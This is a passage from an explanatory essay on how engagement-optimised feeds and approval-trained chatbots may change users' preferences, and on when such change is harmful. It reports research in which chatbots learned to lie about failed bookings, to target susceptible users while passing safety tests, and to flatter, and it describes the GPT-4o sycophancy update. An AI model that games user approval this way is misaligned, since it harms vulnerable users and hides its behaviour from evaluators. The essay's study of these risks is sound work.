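The experiments also provide little evidence about tastes outside politics. About half the posts that X's algorithm showed in 2023 came from entertainment accounts, but nobody asked whether participants' tastes in music, jokes or sports had changed. Someone's taste in cooking videos might be easier to change than their opinion of Donald Trump, and a platform could profit just as much from changing it.

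### A side effect or a learned strategy?

None of these experiments shows that a recommender learned to change its users *because* this led to more engagement. X's algorithm favoured posts that many people had already responded to. The average post in the algorithmic feed had over 13,000 likes, compared with fewer than 3,000 in the chronological one. If popular political posts in 2023 leaned conservative, a system that optimised only for the next click would have shown people more of them, and some people would have changed their minds. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking for engagement.

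A platform could test whether there is more to it than that, starting by looking for items that change people. It could show an item to some users at random and withhold it from others, then offer both groups the same choices a month later. If the first group chose differently even with the same information, and clicked more, the item would have shifted their tastes in a profitable direction. The platform could start with harmless subjects such as baking, since deliberately exposing people to extremist material would be hard to justify.

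The platform would then train two recommenders on the same records, rewarding one only for the immediate click and the other for all the clicks over several months. Suppose the item, like the loaf video, loses clicks at first and gains more later. Neither recommender will show it if influence is only a side effect, but the long-horizon recommender will if it has learned to change people.

A system may also choose the item for innocent reasons, such as finding out what a user likes, so the platform should compare it with items that reveal just as much about her but don't change her tastes. It should also compare items that are equally likely to get a click now, because otherwise a system that changes people without losing immediate clicks would go undetected. The platform can run both systems on old user histories, so nobody has to see the recommendations at this stage.

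Finally, the platform would need to check whether the versions of the feed it kept had changed users more than the versions it rejected. It could do this with its records of past experiments, by comparing versions that had similar immediate engagement. Outside researchers can rearrange a feed with a browser extension, but they would need the company's training data and records to run this test.

### Russell's political claims

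The experiments made realistic changes to real people's feeds, and the results support the cautious version of Russell's claim, that feeds "may be contributing" to political change. X's algorithm changed opinions within seven weeks, including opinions about the war in Ukraine, and hostile posts made people feel colder towards their opponents. But most users were already on the algorithm, so one can't estimate how many minds it has changed by multiplying a five- or seven-point effect by the number of people on X.

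The experiments give much less support to the claim that feeds push people towards whichever extreme they started near. On X, opinions moved in one direction, and Democrats hardly moved. If the algorithm were making everyone more predictable by making them more extreme, Democrats should have moved left. The YouTube experiments found little sign of radicalisation, even when the researchers made the recommendations more one-sided than YouTube's own. None of this evidence comes close to showing that feeds caused a resurgence of fascism or threatened the survival of NATO. It also can't rule out larger effects from the feeds of the mid-2010s, which nobody tested this way and which the companies have since changed.

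Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. On that evidence, a system that maximises engagement would tend to favour political posts, but there is no obvious reason it would favour hostile ones over moderate ones. This finding was exploratory and concerns posts, not people, so it doesn't refute Russell's claim that people with extreme views are easier to predict. None of these experiments tested that claim, but Stray and colleagues recorded 84 million likes, shares and other responses along with the posts people saw. Researchers could use data like these to check whether people whose views become more extreme also become easier to predict.

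## Do chatbots trained on users' approval influence their users in the same way?

Companies train chatbots partly on whether people approve of their replies, so a chatbot, like a feed, can score better by pleasing users than by helping them. This training appears to have made real chatbots more flattering, and in experiments flattering chatbots have made people more convinced that they were in the right. It is much less clear whether chatbots change what people want, or whether any chatbot has learned to change it because that brings more approval later.

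### How approval becomes a reward

A chatbot runs on a language model, which learns first to predict text and then to imitate examples of good replies. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that get high ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's ratings combine several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves, much as X's weights on likes and replies shape its feed.

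People can't rate every reply during training, so engineers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their ratings. Often, paid raters compare two replies, A and B, and the reward model learns to give each one a score, r. It predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If one reply scores one point more than another, people should therefore prefer it about 73% of the time. A company can also train a reward model on its own users' reactions, such as thumbs-up clicks, which cost it nothing.

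Suppose the viewer from the video app tells a chatbot that she wants to leave her job and open a bakery. The chatbot could call the plan brave, or it could ask how many loaves she would have to sell to cover the rent. She may well give the first reply a thumbs-up, but she won't find out which was more useful until after she has signed a lease. Her approval is a proxy with the same weakness as a click, because the company gets it immediately and it records how she felt about the reply rather than whether the reply helped her.

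Meta has tested what happens when a chatbot optimises for such a signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies, and likened this to learning from clicks in a recommender. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight they put on predicted hearts, and tried each on at least a million real prompts. The version with the most weight received 28% more hearts than the one with none, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the gain was roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

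The chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of replies with the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in one example the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. An engineer would spot this quickly, but would find it harder to notice that a chatbot had become slightly too encouraging.

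### What a chatbot can do that a feed can't

Unlike a feed, which has to choose from posts that other people have written, a chatbot writes its own replies, so it can fit its praise to the person's plans and worries. It can also adapt within a conversation. If the would-be baker is annoyed by the question about rent, the chatbot can drop the subject in its next reply.

Chatbots are more limited in another respect, because companies usually train them on large batches of past conversations and optimise one reply at a time. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta tuned the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement. Meta treated each recorded conversation as fixed and optimised only the next reply. The reward came mainly from paid raters' preferences. Meta also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or carry on talking within ten minutes,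 but used these predictions only to help select training examples. A model trained this way is myopic in the same sense as most recommenders.

Meta's tests of new versions took in longer-term effects than the model's training did. Each test compared a new version with an old one for seven days, measuring how regularly people used the characters and how much. Seven of the eight versions Meta released after the launch raised engagement, and the largest rise in the amount of use was 19.4%. Meta also switched to a different training algorithm because it did better in one of these tests. Krueger and colleagues had shown in simulation that this sort of selection, made outside the training itself, can reveal an incentive that myopic training hides. Some of the extra use may have come from new habits rather than better conversation.

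### A chatbot that picks out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation of what training on approval could produce. The simulation started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated Llama's replies. Some users told it about a temptation, such as drugs, as they might tell a therapist. Others asked it to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, or raised political questions.

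The researchers trained the chatbot with *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization*, which suits thumbs-up data because it needs only a good or bad label for each conversation. In each round, the latest version talked to the users, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially high or low ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs to do so, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices. It also agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

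All the users in those runs rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for people seeking therapy. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to a chatbot that indulged them, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on it. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else sensibly. The researchers report that this also happened when the descriptions didn't suggest gullibility.

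A made-up example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 70% of ordinary users and 30% of gameable users give sound advice a thumbs-up, while 5% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable users give one to indulgence. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone sound advice earns approval 69.2% of the time, and indulging everyone earns it 6.7% of the time. Indulging only the gameable users and giving the rest sound advice earns it 70.4% of the time. That barely raises the average, but training uses the rating from each conversation, so the model can learn which kinds of user reward which kinds of reply.

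The safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful advice. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Public tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement) and toxic language often didn't detect any problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

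Much of this differs from the user tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans described. In the therapy setting, the chatbot gave only one reply, and the user already wanted the drugs. The chatbot learned whom to indulge, but changing users would not have raised its ratings. In the booking task, it earned higher ratings by giving people a false belief. The advice setting comes closest to tampering, because the chatbot's first reply influenced what the user did, which affected the user's later ratings. But the researchers had arranged for users who took the harmful action to enjoy it, which they acknowledge was unrealistic. They also tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than one or two steps did.

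Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, but none of the experiments involved real users. Han and colleagues later found some evidence in a real product, where optimising for hearts mostly produced cheerfulness and farewells, along with a lower safety score. These effects are much milder than those in the experiments, but the results are averages over all users or broad types of conversation, so harm to 2% of users would be hard to see.

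### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

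OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it added that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It describes this as an early assessment, and neither account reports the effect of removing only the ratings signal. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but how much is unknown.

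Before the launch, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its other automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI decided to launch it because of their response. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the fault, because a model that has learned to please users will tend to do well when the test is whether users are pleased.

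OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would block a launch over a model's personality or honesty even if the trial with users went well, and would take its expert testers' impressions more seriously. It also planned an optional early testing phase and gave users more control over the chatbot's manner.

In its first account, it also promised to give heavy weight to *long-term* user satisfaction. This would help in the bakery example, because a woman who loses her savings by following a chatbot's advice is unlikely to be satisfied with it. But a longer horizon also creates the incentive in the supermarket loaf example, because a chatbot could then gain by making its users easier to satisfy.

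### What agreeable chatbots do to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When users of a Reddit forum had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models still sided with that person 51% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and rates vary a lot by subject. The programmer Simon Willison quotes 2026 figures from Anthropic, whose automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships.

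Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight exchanges. People who got an agreeable chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who got a critical one (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things (0.22 to 0.75). They trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. The version published in *Science*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers three experiments and 2,405 people.

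These are large effects for one conversation, but the comparison overstates the effect of flattery. The researchers had told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference could have arisen because this criticism made people feel worse about themselves, and the agreeable chatbot may have changed little.

A later paper with some of the same researchers, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), used a fairer comparison by removing praise and agreement from the neutral chatbot's replies in a second step. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot made people no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at seeing that person's side, than a conversation with the neutral one.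 This suggests that criticism explains part of the earlier result, although the two teams asked different questions.

In the main experiment, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times. The table compares the agreeable chatbot with the neutral one. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. A d of 0.2 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

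| Outcome | Effect of the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|
| Preference for asking friends and family for advice over the chatbot | Smaller (d = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with social life | Lower (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable change |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable change |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable change |
| Rating oneself as better than average | No detectable change |

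The first two effects are small, at 0.37 and 0.19 points on seven-point scales. The lack of an effect on self-ratings differs from an earlier result. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. According to PsyPost, agreeable chatbots inflated people's belief that they were better than average, and the researchers warned of AI "echo chambers" that make attitudes more extreme. The results may differ because an argument about politics can flatter people in a way that advice about sleep and friendship doesn't.

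A chatbot's agreement can make a user more certain even if she reasons well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models this and tests it with people trying to discover a hidden rule. Suppose a user thinks the rule is equally likely to allow only even numbers or any number. She asks for examples, and the chatbot, which has picked up her hunch about even numbers, gives her five of them. If it had drawn them at random from the numbers the rule allows, each would double the odds in favour of her hunch, and she could be 97% sure. But it chose them to fit her hunch, so they are not evidence for it. She becomes too certain because she is mistaken about how the chatbot chose its examples. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people called the agreeable chatbot objective about as often as the critical one.

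Not every trial has found an effect. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the kind of chatbot use people were assigned made no significant difference. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

### Flattery, persuasion and changed preferences

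A flattering chatbot tells users that they are already right. The experiments show that people like this and that it can make them surer of themselves, at least for a while. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. If users could choose a chatbot's personality, as OpenAI proposed, many would therefore choose one that flatters them.

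Rathje and colleagues treat it as established that chatbots can move people towards views they didn't hold. But training on approval does little to encourage such persuasion, because people tend to reward agreement. The exceptions are cases like the failed booking, where changing the user's belief leads directly to a better rating. A company or government could also instruct a chatbot to persuade people, but that would be a different problem from a badly chosen proxy.

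The evidence is weakest for lasting changes in preference. People who used the agreeable chatbot for three weeks became relatively more inclined to ask it for advice, which is at least a change in what they were disposed to choose. The researchers measured this while people were still using the chatbot, so the change may have faded afterwards.

Over the three weeks of that experiment, people felt increasingly understood by their chatbot, and the feeling grew faster with the agreeable one. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the users must have changed, perhaps by learning to explain themselves better or by coming to expect less from being understood. The increase was small, and people's mood after each conversation didn't improve in the same way. But it bears on Russell's argument, because if feeling understood makes people press thumbs-up, a chatbot trained to maximize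 approval over several weeks could get more of it by changing its users in this way. The chatbots in the experiment, however, were agreeable only because the researchers had told them to be.

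## When is a change in someone's preferences a harm?

The people who came to feel better understood by their chatbots had changed, but it isn't obvious that the change harmed them. What people want changes all the time, often because someone set out to change it. Someone might come home liking jazz after a friend drags her to a concert. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points out that schools try to make children value fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want to smoke less. If changing what users want were enough to make a feed harmful, teachers and friends would be harmful too.

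Suppose our viewer opens the video app in January to watch cooking videos. The app shows her the supermarket loaf video, then videos about food prices, then videos about the politicians blamed for them. By December she hardly cooks, and she spends an hour every evening watching people shout about politics. If someone had described this to her in January, she would have been appalled. But in December she says she used to be naive and is glad the app opened her eyes.

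### Asking her before and asking her afterwards

By her January preferences, the app has harmed her. One clear advantage of using these preferences is that the app had not yet had a year to influence them. But earlier preferences aren't always better. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a man called Charlie who talks to a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, if our viewer had started the year on political outrage, an app that led her to cookery might count as harmful by her January preferences.

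Judged by her December preferences, the app has helped her. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have defended a test like this for nudges, attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. On their view, a nudge is legitimate if it leaves the person better off by her own judgement. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated her into that judgement. An app that converted our viewer completely would pass Paul and Sunstein's test more easily than one that left her with doubts.

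Her approval might mean little even if nobody had manipulated her. Kanwal and Tran cite research going back to 1956 which found that after people choose between two things, they often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses *adaptive preferences*, which change without the person intending them to. The title refers to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If the app stopped showing our viewer cookery videos, she might stop missing them in much the same way, and her contentment would be poor evidence that she had gained anything.

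Pettigrew proposes a stricter test, in which people must judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Our viewer's year fails this test because she wouldn't have judged it beneficial in January. But under this test, a person's earlier preferences are always enough to rule out a change. A feed that gradually made a man friendlier towards neighbours he hated would also fail if he would have objected at the start.

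### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, to compare rules like these. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, but theirs has a family of them, written R_θ. Here θ is the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she rates the system's actions. Those actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Our viewer can therefore rate the same recommendation differently in January and in December, and the designers have to decide which rating counts.

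In their simplest example, an app can show a man called Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or keep him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. He rates the two actions as follows:

| | App does nothing | App shows conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his original state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

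Before Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, he doesn't want to be shown the videos even in a future where he believes them, but afterward he wants to be shown them even in a future where he no longer believes them. Carroll and colleagues call this case *normatively ambiguous* because no policy is best by both his original ratings and his ratings as a conspiracy theorist.

A recommender that maximises total clicks in effect adds up the ratings Bob gives at each moment. As with the supermarket loaf, an early loss leads to later gains. Over two recommendations, doing nothing scores 20 and the videos score 0. Over three, doing nothing scores 30 and the videos score 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

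This sum treats the two sets of ratings as if they were on the same scale. If Bob had originally rated the videos at −1,000, the system would need 13 recommendations to come out ahead. But the conspiracy theorist could raise his ratings in reply, which Carroll and colleagues compare to strategic voting. They see no obvious way to tell whose ratings are right.

They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose ratings count. The table shows how each would affect Bob if he began in his original state.

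| Objective | Ratings that count | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His ratings at each moment | Converts him if it looks three or more steps ahead | Rewards changing people so that they give higher ratings |
| Final reward | His ratings at the end | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | His ratings at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever he started with |
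| Natural shifts reward | Ratings he would have given without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | His ratings at each moment, but the system may not change how they develop | Leaves him alone | Rules out welcome changes too |
| Myopic reward | His rating of the next step only | Leaves him alone | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
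| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | The designers may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Ratings from every state he could be in | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

The objectives that leave Bob alone can still lead a system to influence other people badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates every step at −10. The natural shifts objective has the same result, because without the system he would have kept longing to be a poet. A myopic system instead gives a reader clickbait because she likes it now, and doesn't count her later disappointment with the whole site.

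The paper also proposes ParetoUD, where "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*. A policy is unambiguously desirable if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state they could reach. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that it can't improve by some of these ratings without making it worse by others. This allows some influence, so an app could turn our viewer into a keen baker if she would approve in every state it could put her in.

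That condition is very demanding because it covers states that only the app would bring about. If the app could make her despise baking, the ratings she would give in that state could block a baking course, even if the app never made that change. So the better a system is at changing people, the less this rule may allow it to do.

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her every time. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the app to leave Bob alone. But the numbers in the two examples are identical, so any formula that uses only those numbers must treat them alike and, if these intuitions are right, will be wrong about at least one of them.

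One could object that the model leaves out the important difference, which is that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model may be incomplete, but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. Kanwal and Tran supply part of what is missing with a model that tracks a person's beliefs separately from her preferences and requires the system not to increase factual errors that influence what she wants. This rule would protect Bob without stopping Diana's trainer. It would help our viewer only if the political videos misled her, because accurate reports can outrage people too.

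### The person she would have become anyway

We could compare our viewer in December with the person she would have been by then without the app, rather than with her January self. The earlier simulation with tastes on a circle used a random feed to estimate this. This comparison is fairer to the app in one respect, because in an election year she might have become interested in politics anyway.

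It is less clear what "without the app" means. Researchers have compared recommenders with chronological feeds, random feeds, other recommenders and no platform at all, and these comparisons can give different answers. If our viewer would otherwise have spent her evenings watching angry television, the app may seem to have changed very little.

The preferences she would have formed without the app are not necessarily good ones either. Kanwal and Tran let the comparison depend on the setting, so designers might compare an AI tutor with a human one. They acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone is already caught up in addiction or violence, because leaving her alone may do more harm than changing her. Researchers can use the comparison to measure how much the app changed someone, but they need another standard to decide whether it should have.

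Kanwal and Tran use the comparison to limit how far and how fast a system may move people. Let Δₜ be the distance at time t between the preferences one would expect with the system and those one would expect without it. The limits are:

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

Here B is a budget for total influence and δ is a cap. Suppose we measure our viewer's taste for political outrage from 0 to 1, and the app raises it by an extra 0.01 each week, so the gap reaches 0.52 after a year. The weekly gaps add up to about 13.8. If the gap had jumped to 0.52 in the first week and stayed there, the total would be about 27. A budget of 20 would therefore allow the gradual change and forbid the sudden one, even though her taste ends up the same in both cases.

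As written, the cap limits the size of the gap, although the paper presents it as a limit on speed. A limit on speed would cap how much the gap grows from one week to the next.

Such limits are attractive because they restrict a system's influence without anyone having to decide which preferences are better, and because they give people time to notice that they are changing. But they would restrict an excellent language course as much as propaganda, unless the designers chose a different baseline or a larger budget for the course. They could also allow changes that are small in each person but matter when they happen to many people. For example, the shift in opinions that X's algorithm caused would be hard to notice in one person but could affect a close election.

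### What people want to want

A person can want something and wish that she didn't. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of such conflicts to feeds. A *first-order desire* is a desire for something, such as another video, and a *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt's standard example is an addict who wants the drug but also wants to stop wanting it. When he gives in, he acts on a desire he doesn't regard as truly his own.

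*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* uses the term *meta-preference* for a preference about a preference. One of its authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender would do him a favour by giving him the taste and a disservice by keeping him from acquiring it.

People also have preferences about *how* they change. Our viewer might be happy to change her politics by reading and arguing, but not through an app that profits from her anger. This helps explain why few people resent a friend who got them into jazz.

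Clicks and viewing times are poor evidence of any of this. As Brown points out, someone may stop at a video only because his spouse is talking to him. Brown also cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. 78% set binding limits without being paid to, and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. This suggests that many people use their phones more than they want to, but the experiment doesn't show whether they also mind how their feeds have changed their tastes.

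Suppose that in August our viewer watches the political videos every night and wishes she could stop. On Frankfurt's view she has a clear complaint, because she resembles the unwilling addict. By December she wants the videos and is happy to want them, so the conflict has gone. She may have changed her mind after thinking it over, or the app may have changed her second-order desires along with her tastes. The paper on meta-preferences recognises the second possibility but argues that meta-preferences are usually more stable than ordinary preferences. For example, walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. Nobody knows how easily a feed could shift meta-preferences over a year.

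The paper suggests asking people's permission in advance, much as film ratings warn viewers what a film contains. A system would first have to predict how each recommendation would change someone, which is far beyond what we can learn from the experiments on real feeds. Asking about each video separately could also miss gradual change. No single video turns a cook into a partisan, so our viewer could honestly agree to each of a thousand videos and still object to the change they produced together.

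Asking first could also prevent people from making discoveries. Brown tells how Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". She could hardly have asked for these recommendations before she knew they were relevant to her.

People can also misread such hints. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim. A platform shows her many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because of where she lives, but she concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives. Her preferences have changed because of a false belief about herself, which an explanation of the recommendations could have corrected.

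### Hidden and exploitative influence

Accounts of manipulation look at how a person's preferences changed, whereas the standards so far mostly compare one set of preferences with another. Brown draws on Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. They discuss a leaked Facebook document, according to which the company could work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". Facebook could have used this to show them advertisements when they were least secure.

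Other philosophers, including Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, deny that manipulation has to be hidden, and the same view appears in the paper on meta-preferences. This seems right, because someone may know that an app saves its most infuriating videos for late at night and still be too tired to stop watching.

If our viewer's app did this to her, it wronged her even if her new political opinions are sensible. If a friend had instead shown her the same facts over dinner and let her argue back, she might have ended up with the same opinions, and her January self might have been just as appalled, but she would have no complaint against her friend. Judging the change by the means used therefore handles education and friendship better than comparing her preferences in January and December.

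But it doesn't cover every harm. The paper on meta-preferences suggests that manipulation is a *deliberate* change in someone's preferences by another party. A recommender that optimises only for the next click doesn't deliberately change anyone's preferences, but our viewer could still lose sleep, friends and an interest she loved as a side effect. Those losses would be a reason to call the change harmful whether or not anyone manipulated her, even if she said in December that she didn't mind.

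### Is it paternalistic to protect old preferences?

Our viewer might reply that all this is condescending. She is an adult, she chose every video, and people are entitled to change their minds about politics. If the company kept serving the tastes she had in January, it would be overruling her current preferences in favour of ones she no longer holds.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which this reply is persuasive. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. If the assistant refused, it would deny her a choice most adults make for themselves. But suppose it had spent months calming her worries about her health, because it had learned that this satisfied her more than encouragement to eat well. Her new request would then partly reflect the assistant's influence,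 so obeying it would not simply be respecting her wishes.

The reply is a good argument against any rule that would freeze people's preferences, because users don't just absorb what a feed shows them. According to Brown, House treated her recommendations as a question about herself that only she could answer. The paper on meta-preferences also rejects preventing all change, because users often consent to having their preferences changed.

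The reply is much weaker against a complaint about manipulation. Even though our viewer chose each video, the app may have exploited her tiredness to get her to choose it. Protecting people from their own later choices also isn't always paternalistic. The people who set limits on their phones had asked for that protection, and a company would hardly respect their agency more by ignoring those limits.

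A company can also restrict its own system without restricting its users. If it stopped rewarding its recommender for changing our viewer's tastes, she could still search for political videos, follow whoever she liked and become angrier if she wanted. She might, however, miss some things she would never have thought to look for but would have come to love.

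## Can a feed's objective be repaired?

Engineers can give a feed a better objective, and they can stop rewarding it for clicks it gets by changing people. Neither repair guarantees that the feed won't change them. Users now have more ways to tell a feed what they want. The European Commission is also pressing some companies to make their feeds depend less on engagement, though its findings against them are still preliminary.

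### Asking people what they think of a post

A platform could ask a small share of its users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add that prediction to its ranking formula. Take the photograph of the loaf and the rant about people who photograph their bread, which scored 0.20 and 0.53 when a reply counted for ten likes. Suppose 60% of people would be glad to have seen the photograph and 20% would be glad to have seen the rant. If w is the weight on this new prediction, the scores are:

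photograph: 0.20 + 0.60w

rant: 0.53 + 0.20w

The photograph ranks first only if w is above about 0.83. With a smaller weight, the feed still puts the rant first despite the survey.

What people say they want can differ greatly from what they engage with. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compares news feeds that young adults put together with a feed that maximises engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. If engagement were even a rough guide to what these people said they wanted, their feeds should have resembled the engagement feed more than the random ones did.

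Milli and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preferences might show people more of the views they already hold. That didn't happen in this study. Participants' feeds had a similar level of exposure to the other political side, and they said they wanted to see diverse views. This is encouraging, but people who arrange a feed for a researcher may include what they think they *ought* to read, then not read it in everyday use.

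Another option is to favour posts that people approve of across political divides, often called *bridging*. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans approve of one post, while 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approve of another. With equal numbers on each side, the first post has the higher average approval, at 47% to 42.5%. A simple bridging formula ranks each post by its approval among whichever side likes it less, so the second post ranks higher, at 40% to 4%. Stray and colleagues spent six months testing five algorithms, some of which favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties. They reported a modest fall in polarisation for all five combined, so it can't be attributed to bridging alone. Bridging may also demote an accurate report of one party's corruption because it annoys that party's supporters.

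A company will also want to know how much engagement it would lose, and whether people would stay. When Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds, the users spent much less time on the platforms. This is a reason for concern, but a chronological feed doesn't select posts at all, so the result is a poor estimate of how much engagement a survey-based feed would lose. The experiments in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* made a gentler change by reordering posts from each person's existing "For You" feed. People compared feeds of twenty posts side by side, which can show that they notice a difference but not which feed they would still be using a year later. The seven-week experiment on X can't show this either, because the researchers paid people to stay on their assigned feeds.

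A drop in engagement is also ambiguous. If our viewer spends 20 minutes less on the app each evening because it has stopped showing her things she regrets watching, the remedy has worked, but the company's figures look the same as if she had grown bored. Over a longer trial, the company could ask people who used the app less whether they were glad to be using it less, and count how many had left.

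Survey answers remain a proxy however carefully a company collects them. By December, the viewer whom the app had converted from cookery to political outrage would have said the political videos were well worth her time. A system trained to maximise her answers over the whole year would therefore have been rewarded for converting her.

### Giving no credit for a changed viewer

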